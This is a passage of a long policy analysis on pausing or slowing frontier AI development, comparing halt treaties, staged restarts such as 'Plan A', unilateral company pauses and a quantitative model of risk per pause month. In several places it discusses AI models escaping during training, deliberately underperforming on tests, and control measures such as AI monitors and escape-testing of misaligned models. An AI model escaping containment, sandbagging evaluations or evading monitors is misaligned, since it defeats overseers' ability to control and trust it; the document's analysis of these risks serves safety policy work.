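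The agreement would have no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. The member countries would hold a review conference every three years. Only the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could amend the agreement, and both countries would have to agree. The agency's director could tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

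A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. It would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. They could respond the same way to a country that had never joined.

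Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the drawbacks of their draft agreement. It would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think continuing the race carries a greater risk of tyranny, since perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

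A halt may also have become harder to carry out since 2025. The draft could then leave the use of existing models largely alone because they didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. If Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up the development of its successors, by the draft's reasoning a halt would now have to cover what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring could become more expensive with delay, or even impossible.

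### Building the switch before using it

In a research agenda published in May 2025, Barnett and Scher separate the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. An "Off Switch" is the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects around the world. A "Halt" is the use of that switch. Barnett and Scher favor an eventual Halt, but mainly ask governments to preserve the option. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could still support the switch, for example as a defense against terrorists, without agreeing in advance on when to use it.

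The Halt could have three stages. First, governments would deal with any AI system that had already escaped or was about to cause a disaster. A short-term pause of months to years would come next. The United States might begin it alone and use its lead to negotiate with other countries, as Lifland later proposed. This pause would give governments time to prepare the third stage, a long-term moratorium that could last "years, decades, or centuries".

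Barnett and Scher rate a Halt as low in risk from loss of control, misuse and war, and medium in risk of locking in a bad regime. They rate an American race to superintelligence as high in all of these risks except misuse. The ratings are their own judgments, and their table also lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a Halt.

Building the switch first may be easier politically, but governments would still have to decide when to press it. Barnett and Scher note that a false alarm would be costly and that pressing the switch too late would be fatal. If nobody can tell where the danger begins, governments may hesitate until it is too late. The agenda leaves open when to press the switch and who should have the authority to do so.

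### Who decides, and what if the answer is never

The value of an open-ended halt depends on the test for ending it, and PauseAI gives more than one. In its list of possible failures, PauseAI asks for broad consensus in one place and for the ability to build "provably safe AI" in another, while in its proposal it asks for a guarantee. Scientists might agree that a system was safe long before anyone could prove it, so the choice of test could change the length of the halt by decades.

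Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. The conditions also include controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the development. Governments might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power, either of which could prolong the halt after the technical work was finished. These conditions appear in the explanation of the draft agreement, but its articles set no test for lifting the ban, so in practice the ban would end when the United States and China agreed to end it.

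Under that arrangement, the two governments could resume while most scientists still objected, perhaps because both wanted the military benefits. Or one government could refuse to resume after scientists were satisfied, for example because it was behind and preferred that frontier development stay halted. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a way to carry out the 2025 superintelligence statement, but the draft agreement gives scientists and the public no vote, even though the statement requires their support.

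Even a better judge would need evidence about a kind of system that the halt prevents anyone from building. Supporters would get around this by allowing a little development under strict control. Barnett and Scher suggest a single international project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, that would develop advanced AI slowly and cautiously during the moratorium. Irving's interview with Reed describes a research effort called Resolution, which would use mathematical models and small experiments to study problems expected above human level. Both approaches could produce better evidence than a race would, but moving from the strongest tested system to a stronger one would still mean accepting a risk that nobody had fully measured.

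PauseAI says that safety may never be shown because alignment may be unsolvable, and that in this case nobody should ever train such systems. Others hope to make the people working on the problem smarter. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that humanity doesn't need to delay superintelligence forever, because several decades without it could bring genetic engineering that produces much smarter humans. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Bostrom notes that the two propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to want superintelligence eventually. Barnett and Scher add other possibilities, such as simulating whole human brains on computers or finding a kind of AI that is easier to make safe.

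These answers replace one unsolved problem with others. Children engineered at the start of a halt would need more than twenty years to grow up and train as researchers, and they might not solve alignment either. The agreement would have to last that long, and Scher and colleagues admit that it might not. Leaders could have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence and ending the agreement to build it themselves. The halt would then end before anyone had shown that superintelligence was safe.

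Some opponents fear instead that the halt would succeed and humanity would never build superintelligence. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) calls that outcome worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy argues that a pause would probably scare off the investment that drives AI progress, and that restarting would be hard. PauseAI would accept never building superintelligence if the alternative were building it unsafely. It tries to make a needless permanent ban less likely by stating in advance the condition for resuming development, but this helps only if people can tell when that condition has been met.

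## The case for slowing in stages, with conditions for resuming

Supporters of slowing in stages ask whether the next model is safe enough to build. If it is, developers build it, study it and stop again. This is a narrower question than the one raised by supporters of an open-ended halt, who would wait for evidence about superintelligence.

### Pause, advance, pause again

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a pause of this kind in *We're not ready* (2023). Development would resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would pause again before the risk stopped being negligible. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at 10 to 90 percent if advanced AI came relatively soon and development continued roughly as it was going in 2023. With a range that wide, it would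 be hard to approve all development up to superintelligence in advance, but people might still agree on the next stage.

The combined risk of all the steps has to be negligible. Twenty steps that each add 0.01 of hazard give a total hazard, H, of 0.2, or an 18 percent chance of catastrophe. If each adds 0.001, the chance is about 2 percent. A regulator who doesn't know how many steps remain would therefore have to set a very low limit for each.

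Another proposal from 2023 set conditions for both starting and ending the pause. Development would continue until a model reached a set level of danger on fairly standard tests, with some margin for error. The developer would then have to stop until it gave enough evidence that the danger wouldn't materialize. Companies would lose no time while their models were harmless, and the public would only have to agree on what to do if a test came out badly, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

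But a model could escape during training or testing, before anyone had the test results. It could also do badly on tests on purpose, to seem less capable than it was. OpenAI's July incident makes the risk of escape hard to dismiss.

People often ask supporters of a pause how anyone will know when to end it. A reply to the LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* points out that a slowdown raises the same question, because somebody has to judge whether each step is safe. According to the reply, the only extra evidence from continuing is that everyone is still alive. That goes too far, since researchers may also learn something by studying the stronger model. Still, anyone confident enough to approve the next step of a slowdown should be equally willing to end a pause to take that step.

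### Red lights and green lights

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the essay, which was published in March. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably be restraining AI development quite a lot. He especially wants governments to have the option, and he calls creating it "building the brakes". Much of the essay is about the practical difficulties, and some of the worst arise when a halt is meant to be followed by something else.

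Inspectors can enforce a halt if they know that nobody is training a stronger model, but to let development resume they need to know whether a particular model is safe, which requires looking much more closely at how its developer made it. Carlsmith expects that countries would struggle to evaluate models together without sharing algorithms and other valuable secrets. The country in the lead would have the most to lose. He notes that sharing might not matter if security at the labs were so poor that rivals could steal the secrets anyway.

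Governments could agree to a halt first and work out the conditions for resuming later. MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement comes close to this, since its articles contain no test for lifting the ban. Carlsmith objects that the halt may not last long enough. Algorithms are harder to police than chips, and as they improve, any chips that inspectors have missed become more useful to anyone who cheats. If a halt starts to weaken after a few years, its members will quickly need a way to approve safer development, and they will have to negotiate it while they are losing trust in one another.

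Carlsmith also worries that a body able to approve frontier AI for the whole world would hold a great deal of power, and that the easiest way to run it may be to put all development in one place. He thinks international restraint should probably include safety research and a way to resume, but he expects both to concentrate power further.

### Plan A, stage by stage

The most detailed proposal for a staged restart is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on how the plan would work. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as the group thinks it really would. Scott Alexander, who wrote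 some of *Plan A* but isn't a listed author, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

| Stage | What it is for | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s: a US–China deal and a halt to new training | Ending the race | Both countries can inspect nearly all AI chips |
| Early 2030s: training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability | Getting better AI without a new race | Data centers can contain AI as capable as the best humans, even if it is misaligned |
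| Mid-2030s: a pause at about the level of top human geniuses | Using that AI to solve alignment and much else | Near certainty that the AI is aligned |
| About 2040: aligned AI takes over safeguards such as control of nuclear weapons | Removing the danger that people break the deal or start a war | An alignment method that works for superintelligence |
| From 2040: development of superintelligence | Planning humanity's long-term future | |

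The deal comes first because, in the story, American officials believe China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed alone. China has similar fears about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and move the old ones into data centers that both can audit. The group estimates the countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet and would take a year or two to prepare.

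Plan A contains two pauses, one near today's level of capability and one much higher. During the first, training stops around the world while the two countries negotiate, though existing models can keep running. Between the pauses, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train new models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the new models.

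Plan A also addresses Carlsmith's problem with shared secrets by requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms and let others examine their models, so that American and Chinese inspectors can study the same evidence. The companies keep their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, because a secret project could use them to catch up very quickly. This openness makes green lights easier to give, but the American companies would have to give up much of their research advantage. The group expects the leading companies to oppose the plan strongly.

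The second pause is the center of the plan. The AI of the mid-2030s would be about as capable as the most brilliant people, with millions or even billions of copies. The plan's main protection is control, meaning security that would hold even if the AI tried to escape. The AI might also be safe because it wouldn't be so different from current AI, for which existing alignment methods more or less work, but the plan doesn't rely on that.

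Some of this security is physical. The data centers' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also deliberately build some misaligned models, under much stricter conditions, to find out whether they could hack or talk their way out. If a model makes progress towards escape, people are prepared to bargain with it. None of this would contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before one is built.

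These AIs would first help make themselves more trustworthy. They could then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment, perhaps replacing current AI with a more mathematical kind whose behavior people can prove things about. Asking possibly misaligned AIs to solve misalignment is circular, and control only partly removes this problem. Control measures can stop a model from escaping, but they can't reveal whether its alignment proposal contains a subtle flaw. People would have to be able to check the AIs' work, at least until they had reason to trust them.

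State hazard continues during this pause, as it does during any pause, and with AI this capable it could be far higher than it is today. Suppose the security has a 0.1 percent chance of failing catastrophically in any month. The chance of a catastrophic failure is then about 6 percent over five years and 11 percent over ten. So this second pause shouldn't last longer than it has to, unless the research makes the AI safer as it goes along. Alexander says the plan is to spend about ten years at this level, but the story reaches the next stage around 2040, after roughly half that time.

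Pausing when AI reaches the level of human genius would also forgo fewer benefits than pausing at today's level. In the story, these AIs cure various diseases and do most white-collar work, and governments share out the proceeds. The payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are fictional and extraordinary. But if AI at this level could cure most diseases, it would prevent many of the deaths that Bostrom counts against waiting for superintelligence.

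In the story, people become very certain around 2040 that the AI is aligned, and they hand it what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence requires a stricter test, because a method that works for AI of human ability may fail for something much smarter. Superintelligence follows soon after the handover in the story, mostly to keep the narrative moving. If the AIs said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to be sure, Alexander would give them until 2100.

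The plan's later conditions are harder to check. Inspectors can count chips, and security teams can try to break into a data center, but nobody knows what observations would justify near certainty about alignment. The political will to wait for that certainty comes partly from AI forecasters that voters have learned to trust, so the public would be relying on advice from AI systems to judge when such systems can be trusted.

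### Why the authors would not stop for longer

The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and lasting halt, which it calls Plan S. Lifland, one of the group's researchers, gives MIRI's draft agreement as the example. Plan S is the better of the two plans for someone who expects a deal to last and thinks stronger AI would increase the danger more than it would help with safety.

The group is mainly worried that the deal would collapse. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed after decades of little progress on alignment, the race would resume. The group would prefer to make use of the time while an agreement holds.

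The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss are another reason to hurry. China or the United States might use hidden chips to train a dangerous military AI. A computing job that takes two months on all of a country's chips would take about eleven years on 1.5 percent of them, and better algorithms would shorten that. The group estimates that a secret project of this size would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an explosion in AI capability. Plan A is supposed to have aligned AI ready by then.

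A long halt also becomes harder to maintain as chips and methods improve, because dangerous training may eventually fit on a university's computers. MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason. Governments could easily delay this, but to prevent it they might have to police research very intrusively or hold back the whole economy. Alexander also repeats his 2023 point that other dangers build up during a delay. He thinks this allows a somewhat longer wait than the other reasons do, though still decades rather than centuries.

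These arguments count against waiting fifty years without a plan, but they are weaker against a halt of five or ten years. The group itself says the best versions of Plan S would admit that the deal will end some day. Such a halt would stop capability from rising for several years while people thought about how to proceed, and then allow development to resume. That is close to Plan A with a longer first pause. It would also postpone the most dangerous part of Plan A, which is building and running vast numbers of AIs that are as capable as the best human researchers and may be misaligned.

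One of the authors told a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested several other slower plans. One would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, instead of building huge data centers while holding algorithms back, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, but an author replied that smarter people might simply race to superintelligence faster.

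The plan's openness about research was more controversial. One commenter feared that somebody would publish a method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such discoveries. The author who replied saw some benefit in this but thought it would make the risks harder for the public to judge. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, either could use it in secret, and the agreement would depend on both being too frightened to try.

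### If the talks fail

China may refuse the deal, and the American government may make some bad decisions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be good to start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement, whereas in their story the international agreement comes first. They had spent "the better part of a week" on the domestic proposals, which were much less developed than Plan A.

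In the December proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards, Lifland gives Plan A and Plan S as examples of the deal to seek. Under the last resort, which the group calls Plan B, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The overall aim would be to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people knew with high confidence how to make it safe.

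Plan B drops Plan A's condition that American companies advance when the next step is safe enough. They advance instead when China is about to overtake them, so a developer could have to train its next model even after finding that it was probably unsafe. Before Plan B begins, somebody has to decide that the talks have failed. China's government could keep negotiating for years to get a better deal or to gain time to catch up, and Washington would find it hard to tell which. American companies that wanted to resume would have a strong incentive to favor the second explanation.

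Lifland's sequence still has an advantage over waiting for a treaty before slowing down. The pause gives China some evidence that the United States is serious, and if the talks fail quickly, the United States loses a few months of its lead. Longer talks would leave less of that lead for Plan B.

### One company stopping alone

A company can try something similar without government involvement. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage the risks. It also warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

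*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post written in response, proposed that Anthropic stop anyway for three months. The company would put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other labs to join. The post noted that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too", and argued that less willing companies couldn't catch up much in three months. A commenter objected that a company could do this only once, and that it was very unlikely to lead to a global pause.

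In August OpenAI paused some of its work, and Altman said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic replied, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI hadn't invited others to join its pause, so this was a poor test of whether rivals would follow, though it does show how easily a rival can find a reason not to.

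The argument became much sharper on 31 October, when Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacked what he saw as a growing movement for companies to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He describes its position as being that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI on their own. His main objection is that the movement has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

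Alexander supports a global pause, preferably for decades. He calls any plan for one "Plan A", a broader use of the name than the AI Futures Project's. If a global pause proves impossible, his "Plan C" is for safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves, lasting as long as their joint lead over everyone else. This is a joint version of the surgical pause he described in 2023. Nobody could carry out Plan C if these companies had already stopped and their safety researchers had quit.

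An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and humanity survives 90 percent of the time with one and 40 percent of the time without. The overall chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45

Suppose the most careful company stops for good, and this lowers the chance of survival without a global pause from 40 to 30 percent. The chance of a global pause would then have to rise from 10 to 25 percent to keep the overall chance of survival at 45 percent. Alexander thinks one company stopping alone would barely raise the chance of a global pause, or even reduce it.

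Three days later, Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had chosen a weak version of the idea and had admitted this deep in his post. In Irving's version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. Its staff keep their jobs and move to alignment research and products. If other companies don't pause in response, the company resumes training.

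A pause like this would do far less harm if it failed. In the invented example, if it lowered the chance of survival without a global pause by only one point, to 39 percent, it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a global pause from 10 to about 12 percent. Alexander's main objection, that a company that stops gives up its place in the lead, is much weaker when the company can start again after a few months. The decision still depends on how likely others are to follow, but that estimate no longer has to be very optimistic.

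Irving also thinks a company could pause by itself more easily than several could agree to pause together. It could define the pause around its own teams and projects, then work with other companies and governments to turn that definition into a common standard. Alexander's preferred route requires competitors to agree on what counts as a pause before any of them begins.

They also disagree about how easily a company could commit to a conditional pause. Irving argues that this would be hard, even though the company gives up less than in a plain pause, because it would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, and companies don't usually do that. This is a good point, but it also applies to his own proposal. If a rival paused some of its work, as OpenAI did in August, the company would have to decide whether that was enough. A fixed limit such as three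 months would at least make the decision to resume simpler.

Alexander and Irving still disagree about when a careful company should use its lead. Alexander wants to save as much of it as possible for the end, when the most advanced AI can be studied. Irving would risk some of it earlier for a chance that others will join. If they did, the size of the lead would matter less. The choice depends partly on how much more useful the last months are for alignment research, and partly on whether a company can be trusted to stop then. If it can't, the pause that Alexander wants to save the lead for would never happen.

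In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees less practical difference between the two sides than Alexander does. He concedes that a global pause may not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could damage Plan C. He thinks reasonable forms would probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

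In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that what Plan C asks of companies before they pause amounts to the familiar plan in which the good people build dangerous AI as fast as possible so that the bad people don't get there first. Companies need a lead before they can use it for safety work, and the obvious way to get a bigger lead is to speed up. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one.

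## How much risk each added month removes

Alexander and Irving disagree about when a careful company should use up its lead, and the answer depends partly on how much risk an extra month removes. Most people who want a pause think the first month would help, but they differ on how much the twentieth or the two-hundredth would. This largely explains why some ask for a year and others for decades.

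### Whether the returns diminish

Opponents of an indefinite pause usually expect diminishing returns. Extra time allows more safety research and better policy, but researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, and they can't do better than solving them all. In a simple version of this view, the benefit is proportional to the logarithm of how long the fastest stretch of AI progress lasts. Stretching that period from six months to a year would then help as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to arrange. Short pauses might also help by giving leaders time to notice what is happening before they have to act.

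Supporters of very long pauses reply that later years could be worth more than early ones, because a good outcome may require people to solve every one of several problems. Suppose there are four problems, people have an even chance of solving each one now, and every ten years of waiting halves the chance of failing at any one of them. For a single problem, the chance of success rises from 50 to 75 percent in the first decade and to 88 percent in the second, so returns diminish from the start. The chance of solving all four rises from 6 to 32 percent in the first decade and to 59 percent in the second. The second decade adds slightly more than the first, although the third adds less than either.

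Research might also speed up during a long pause, for example if genetic engineering produced more intelligent researchers. There could also be a threshold at which humanity became wise enough to make one very good decision about AI, such as to keep waiting until the risk was acceptable. The last bit of progress needed to reach that threshold would be extremely valuable.

The threshold argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between one year and fifty, each added year has the same small chance of reaching it, and returns are constant. The argument about smarter researchers applies only to pauses lasting decades. The argument about several problems is better, but it depends on how many problems need solving. Some supporters of a pause lasting decades want people to work out which AI systems are conscious, how to stop AI from concentrating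 power and how to protect people from AI that is very good at persuasion. Some of these questions may need progress in philosophy, which is usually slow. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has fewer problems to solve and less reason to expect the later years to reduce risk the most.

AI might do some of this work much faster than people. But people can often judge progress in philosophy only by whether an argument convinces them, and it may be easier for an AI to write convincing arguments than correct ones. If so, AI would save less time than we would expect from its speed.

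Another view is that good management matters more than length. If AI systems do most of the safety research during a pause, the people in charge have to decide which systems to trust, watch for sabotage and make sense of ambiguous results. Good managers might get ten times as much out of a year as poor ones, so one well-run year could be better than three badly run ones. Making the pause ten times as long, by contrast, would take immense diplomacy.

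Management hardly matters to someone who expects alignment to fail whatever researchers do. If everyone dies soon after a fixed-term pause ends, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because it gives everyone three times as many extra years of life. On this view, the returns to a longer pause don't diminish, but the pause doesn't reduce the risk.

### A formula for the remaining risk

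Gan's economic model can be used to calculate how much risk each added month removes, given some assumptions. It covers the 18-month takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's example, which carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later AI model by the same proportion.

Suppose the lab pauses for d months at the very beginning. The remaining risk depends on three numbers:

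- A is the cumulative hazard that lies ahead if the lab doesn't pause, here 1.386.
- w is the monthly state hazard of the model that stays in use during the pause. It is 0.00235, or a little over 0.2 percent a month.
- m is the rate at which safety research reduces hazard. It is 0.0861 a month, which means that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that rate, hazard halves about every eight months.

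During the pause only state hazard remains. It starts at w and shrinks as research continues, so after u months it is w × e^(−mu) a month. Adding this up over the whole pause gives w(1 − e^(−md))/m. After the pause, the lab follows the path it would have followed anyway, at the same pace, although it would have more chips by then and could go faster. Every hazard on that path is now smaller by a factor of e^(−md). The total is

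H(d) = w(1 − e^(−md))/m + A × e^(−md)

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), as before. For a 12-month pause, e^(−md) is 0.356. The danger ahead falls from 1.386 to 0.493, while waiting adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

That 40 percent is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project, which judged that the chance would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes that a one-year pause would lower the chance by the same amount and chooses m to fit. The speed of safety research in the model is therefore based on one group's judgment about a policy other than a pause.

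The table applies the formula to other lengths and starting risks. Only the 40 percent is Gan's figure. A and w change in the same proportion in the columns that start at 99 and 25 percent, while m stays the same.

| Length of pause | Starting risk 99% | Starting risk 75% | Starting risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 75% | 25% |
| 6 months | 94% | 57% | 16% |
| 12 months | 82% | 40% | 10% |
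| 24 months | 48% | 18% | 4.1% |
| 36 months | 25% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| 48 months | 15% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

### Why the starting risk matters

If risk starts at 25 percent, the first year of a pause removes 15 percentage points, the second 6 and the third about 2. If it starts at 99 percent, the first year removes 17 points, the second 33 and the third 23. Researchers work equally fast in both cases, and the returns differ because of how hazard converts to probability.

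To see why, ignore the small danger from waiting. An extra month then lowers the cumulative hazard by m × H. The probability of catastrophe changes by e^(−H) for each unit of hazard, so the monthly fall in probability is

m × H × e^(−H)

An added month removes the most risk when H is 1, which corresponds to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risk starts above that level, each month removes more than the one before until the risk falls to 63 percent. Returns diminish from then on, or from the first month if the risk starts below 63 percent.

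This is because, when the hazard is very high, AI has several opportunities to cause a catastrophe, and any one of them would be enough. Preventing one does little to reduce the risk until only one is left, when preventing it reduces the risk a great deal. The example with four problems to solve works in much the same way.

At a starting risk of 75 percent, the risk removed by each added month rises only briefly. The first month removes about 3.0 points, and the most valuable month, about four months in, removes 3.2. A month removes 1.3 points after two years and only 0.5 after three. Returns diminish even faster than in the logarithmic view. An 18-month pause doubles the 18-month takeoff and lowers the risk from 75 to 27 percent, a fall of 48 points. Doubling the total time again would take a pause of four and a half years and remove only another 23 points.

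People who agree about how productive safety research is can therefore still disagree about how long a pause should be. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent can reasonably dismiss a six-month pause, which would leave it at 94 percent, and still want a three-year pause. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent would expect most of the benefit in the first year and may not think a third year is worthwhile.

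A high starting risk isn't enough to justify a pause of decades, though. Even if the risk starts at 99 percent, the most valuable months come about a year and a half into the pause. They would come after about 15 years only if safety research were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. Most people who ask for decades seem to think that alignment research is slow. Yudkowsky's rough guess of at least 30 years is an example.

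The danger from existing models also matters more when research is slow. With Gan's numbers and a starting risk of 75 percent, that danger would add up to less than 3 percent even if the pause never ended, because researchers would keep making the model safer. If research were a tenth as productive, the model would stay dangerous for longer, and the risk could never fall below 24 percent. A very long pause might therefore require withdrawing some models from use.

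### What people do with the time

The value of m depends partly on what the lab does with its chips. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because people learn from studying the models already in use. The other half depends on how many chips do safety research, with strongly diminishing returns. A lab that moves all its capability-research chips to safety research has 11 times as much computing power for safety research, but learns only 2.16 times as fast as usual. A lab that uses all its chips to serve customers learns half as fast as usual.

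From a starting risk of 75 percent, a year-long pause leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe if every chip goes to customers, 40 percent with the usual amount of safety research, and 15 percent if the freed chips go to safety research. A six-month pause of that last kind leaves 37 percent, which is slightly better than a full year with the usual amount of safety research. An agreement that specifies only the length of the pause would therefore omit how the chips are used, which matters at least as much.

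This supports the view that good management can make up for a shorter pause. Apart from the danger of waiting, the formula depends only on m multiplied by d, so tripling research productivity lowers the risk as much as tripling the length of the pause. With that danger included, tripling productivity is slightly better, because the existing model has less time to cause harm. One year at three times Gan's rate leaves a 6.9 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 8.5 percent after three years at Gan's rate.

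But a longer pause would also let managers be more careful about which AI they use. As an invented example, suppose an older AI makes safety research five times as fast and has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a newer one makes it 20 times as fast but has a 2 percent chance each year. If the work would take 60 years without AI, the older AI would finish it in 12 years at a total risk of about 1.2 percent, and the newer one in three years at about 6 percent. Good managers with 12 years would choose the older AI. With only three years, they would have to use the newer one or leave most of the work undone.

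### Earlier or later months

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks a pause is worth much more, plausibly ten times as much, once AI can help significantly with the problems the pause is meant to address. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, but he admits that arguing about exact timing could do harm if it made any pause less likely.

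Governments could also pause more than once. An early pause would give them practice at running one and leave inspectors in place for the next. If researchers used the early pause well, the AI systems available during the later one might be more trustworthy. But as Bostrom warned, people might refuse a second pause if the first achieved nothing.

The right moment to start a pause is hard to recognize, and waiting for it gives companies that know a pause is coming a reason to get as far as they can first. Setting a date in advance would avoid arguments about whether the moment had arrived, but companies would then know exactly how long they had to rush ahead.

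In Gan's model, the value of a short pause at any date is

m × A − w

measured in cumulative hazard saved per month. The first part is the benefit of learning more before facing the danger ahead, and the second is the danger from the existing model in the meantime. At the beginning this comes to 0.117. Later on A is smaller, because some of the danger has already passed. Meanwhile w is larger, because the lab is now pausing with a more capable model in use. The value drops below zero 15.9 months into the 18-month takeoff.

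The next table shows how much this matters for a full year's pause. It uses the same assumptions, a starting risk of 75 percent and the usual amount of safety research. The model was again fitted to the 40 percent figure, and the later results follow from Gan's formulas.

| Start of a 12-month pause | Monthly hazard of the model in use | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.002 | 40% |
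| Month 6 | 0.005 | 43% |
| Month 12 | 0.018 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 0.051 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.18 | 90% |

A pause that starts at month 6 works almost as well as one that starts at month 0. Starting at month 17 is worse than not pausing at all, because the lab spends a year running a model that could cause a catastrophe in any month. The lab could avoid this by also taking the model out of use. If researchers still learned as quickly, the same pause would then leave a chance of about 62 percent, though studying a model is harder when nobody is running it.

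Waiting until the last safe moment to pause is risky. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the final three months, when progress is fastest, so starting a few weeks late could turn a useful pause into a harmful one. Starting too early would do much less harm, which is a reason to err on the early side.

Gan then tests two reasons to start the pause later. Safety research might become more productive as models improve, which is close to Davidson's argument, and knowledge about early models might stop being useful for later ones. In these tests the lab moves its freed chips to safety research, so a year's pause at the beginning leaves a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

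If productivity triples over the takeoff, the best time to start a pause is still the beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the end, the best start moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. If both happen, the best start is month 9.2. A pause starting then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only about three points lower than the 30 percent for a pause at the beginning.

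Gan doesn't try a factor as large as Davidson's. If safety research became ten times as productive over the takeoff and none of its results went out of date, the best start under the same formulas would be around month 6, and the remaining risk would be about 13 percent instead of 15. The gain is small because a year of research at the beginning already removes most of the risk in this scenario. If research were less productive to begin with, improving it would matter more.

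Gan and Davidson may not disagree much. Gan's month 0 is when AI can already automate software engineering, which may well be late enough for Davidson. The model doesn't cover pauses that start years before that milestone. Together, their arguments favor starting a pause when AI first becomes a real help with research, and well before the last few months of the takeoff.

### No pause or the whole lead

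Gan proves from this formula that if a lab pauses at most once and then continues along its old path, its best choice is either not to pause or to pause for as long as its lead allows. A pause of intermediate length is never strictly better. Each month of research reduces both the danger ahead and the danger of waiting by 8.3 percent, so if the first month is worth taking, the second is too, although it removes less hazard. The result also holds when knowledge goes out of date.

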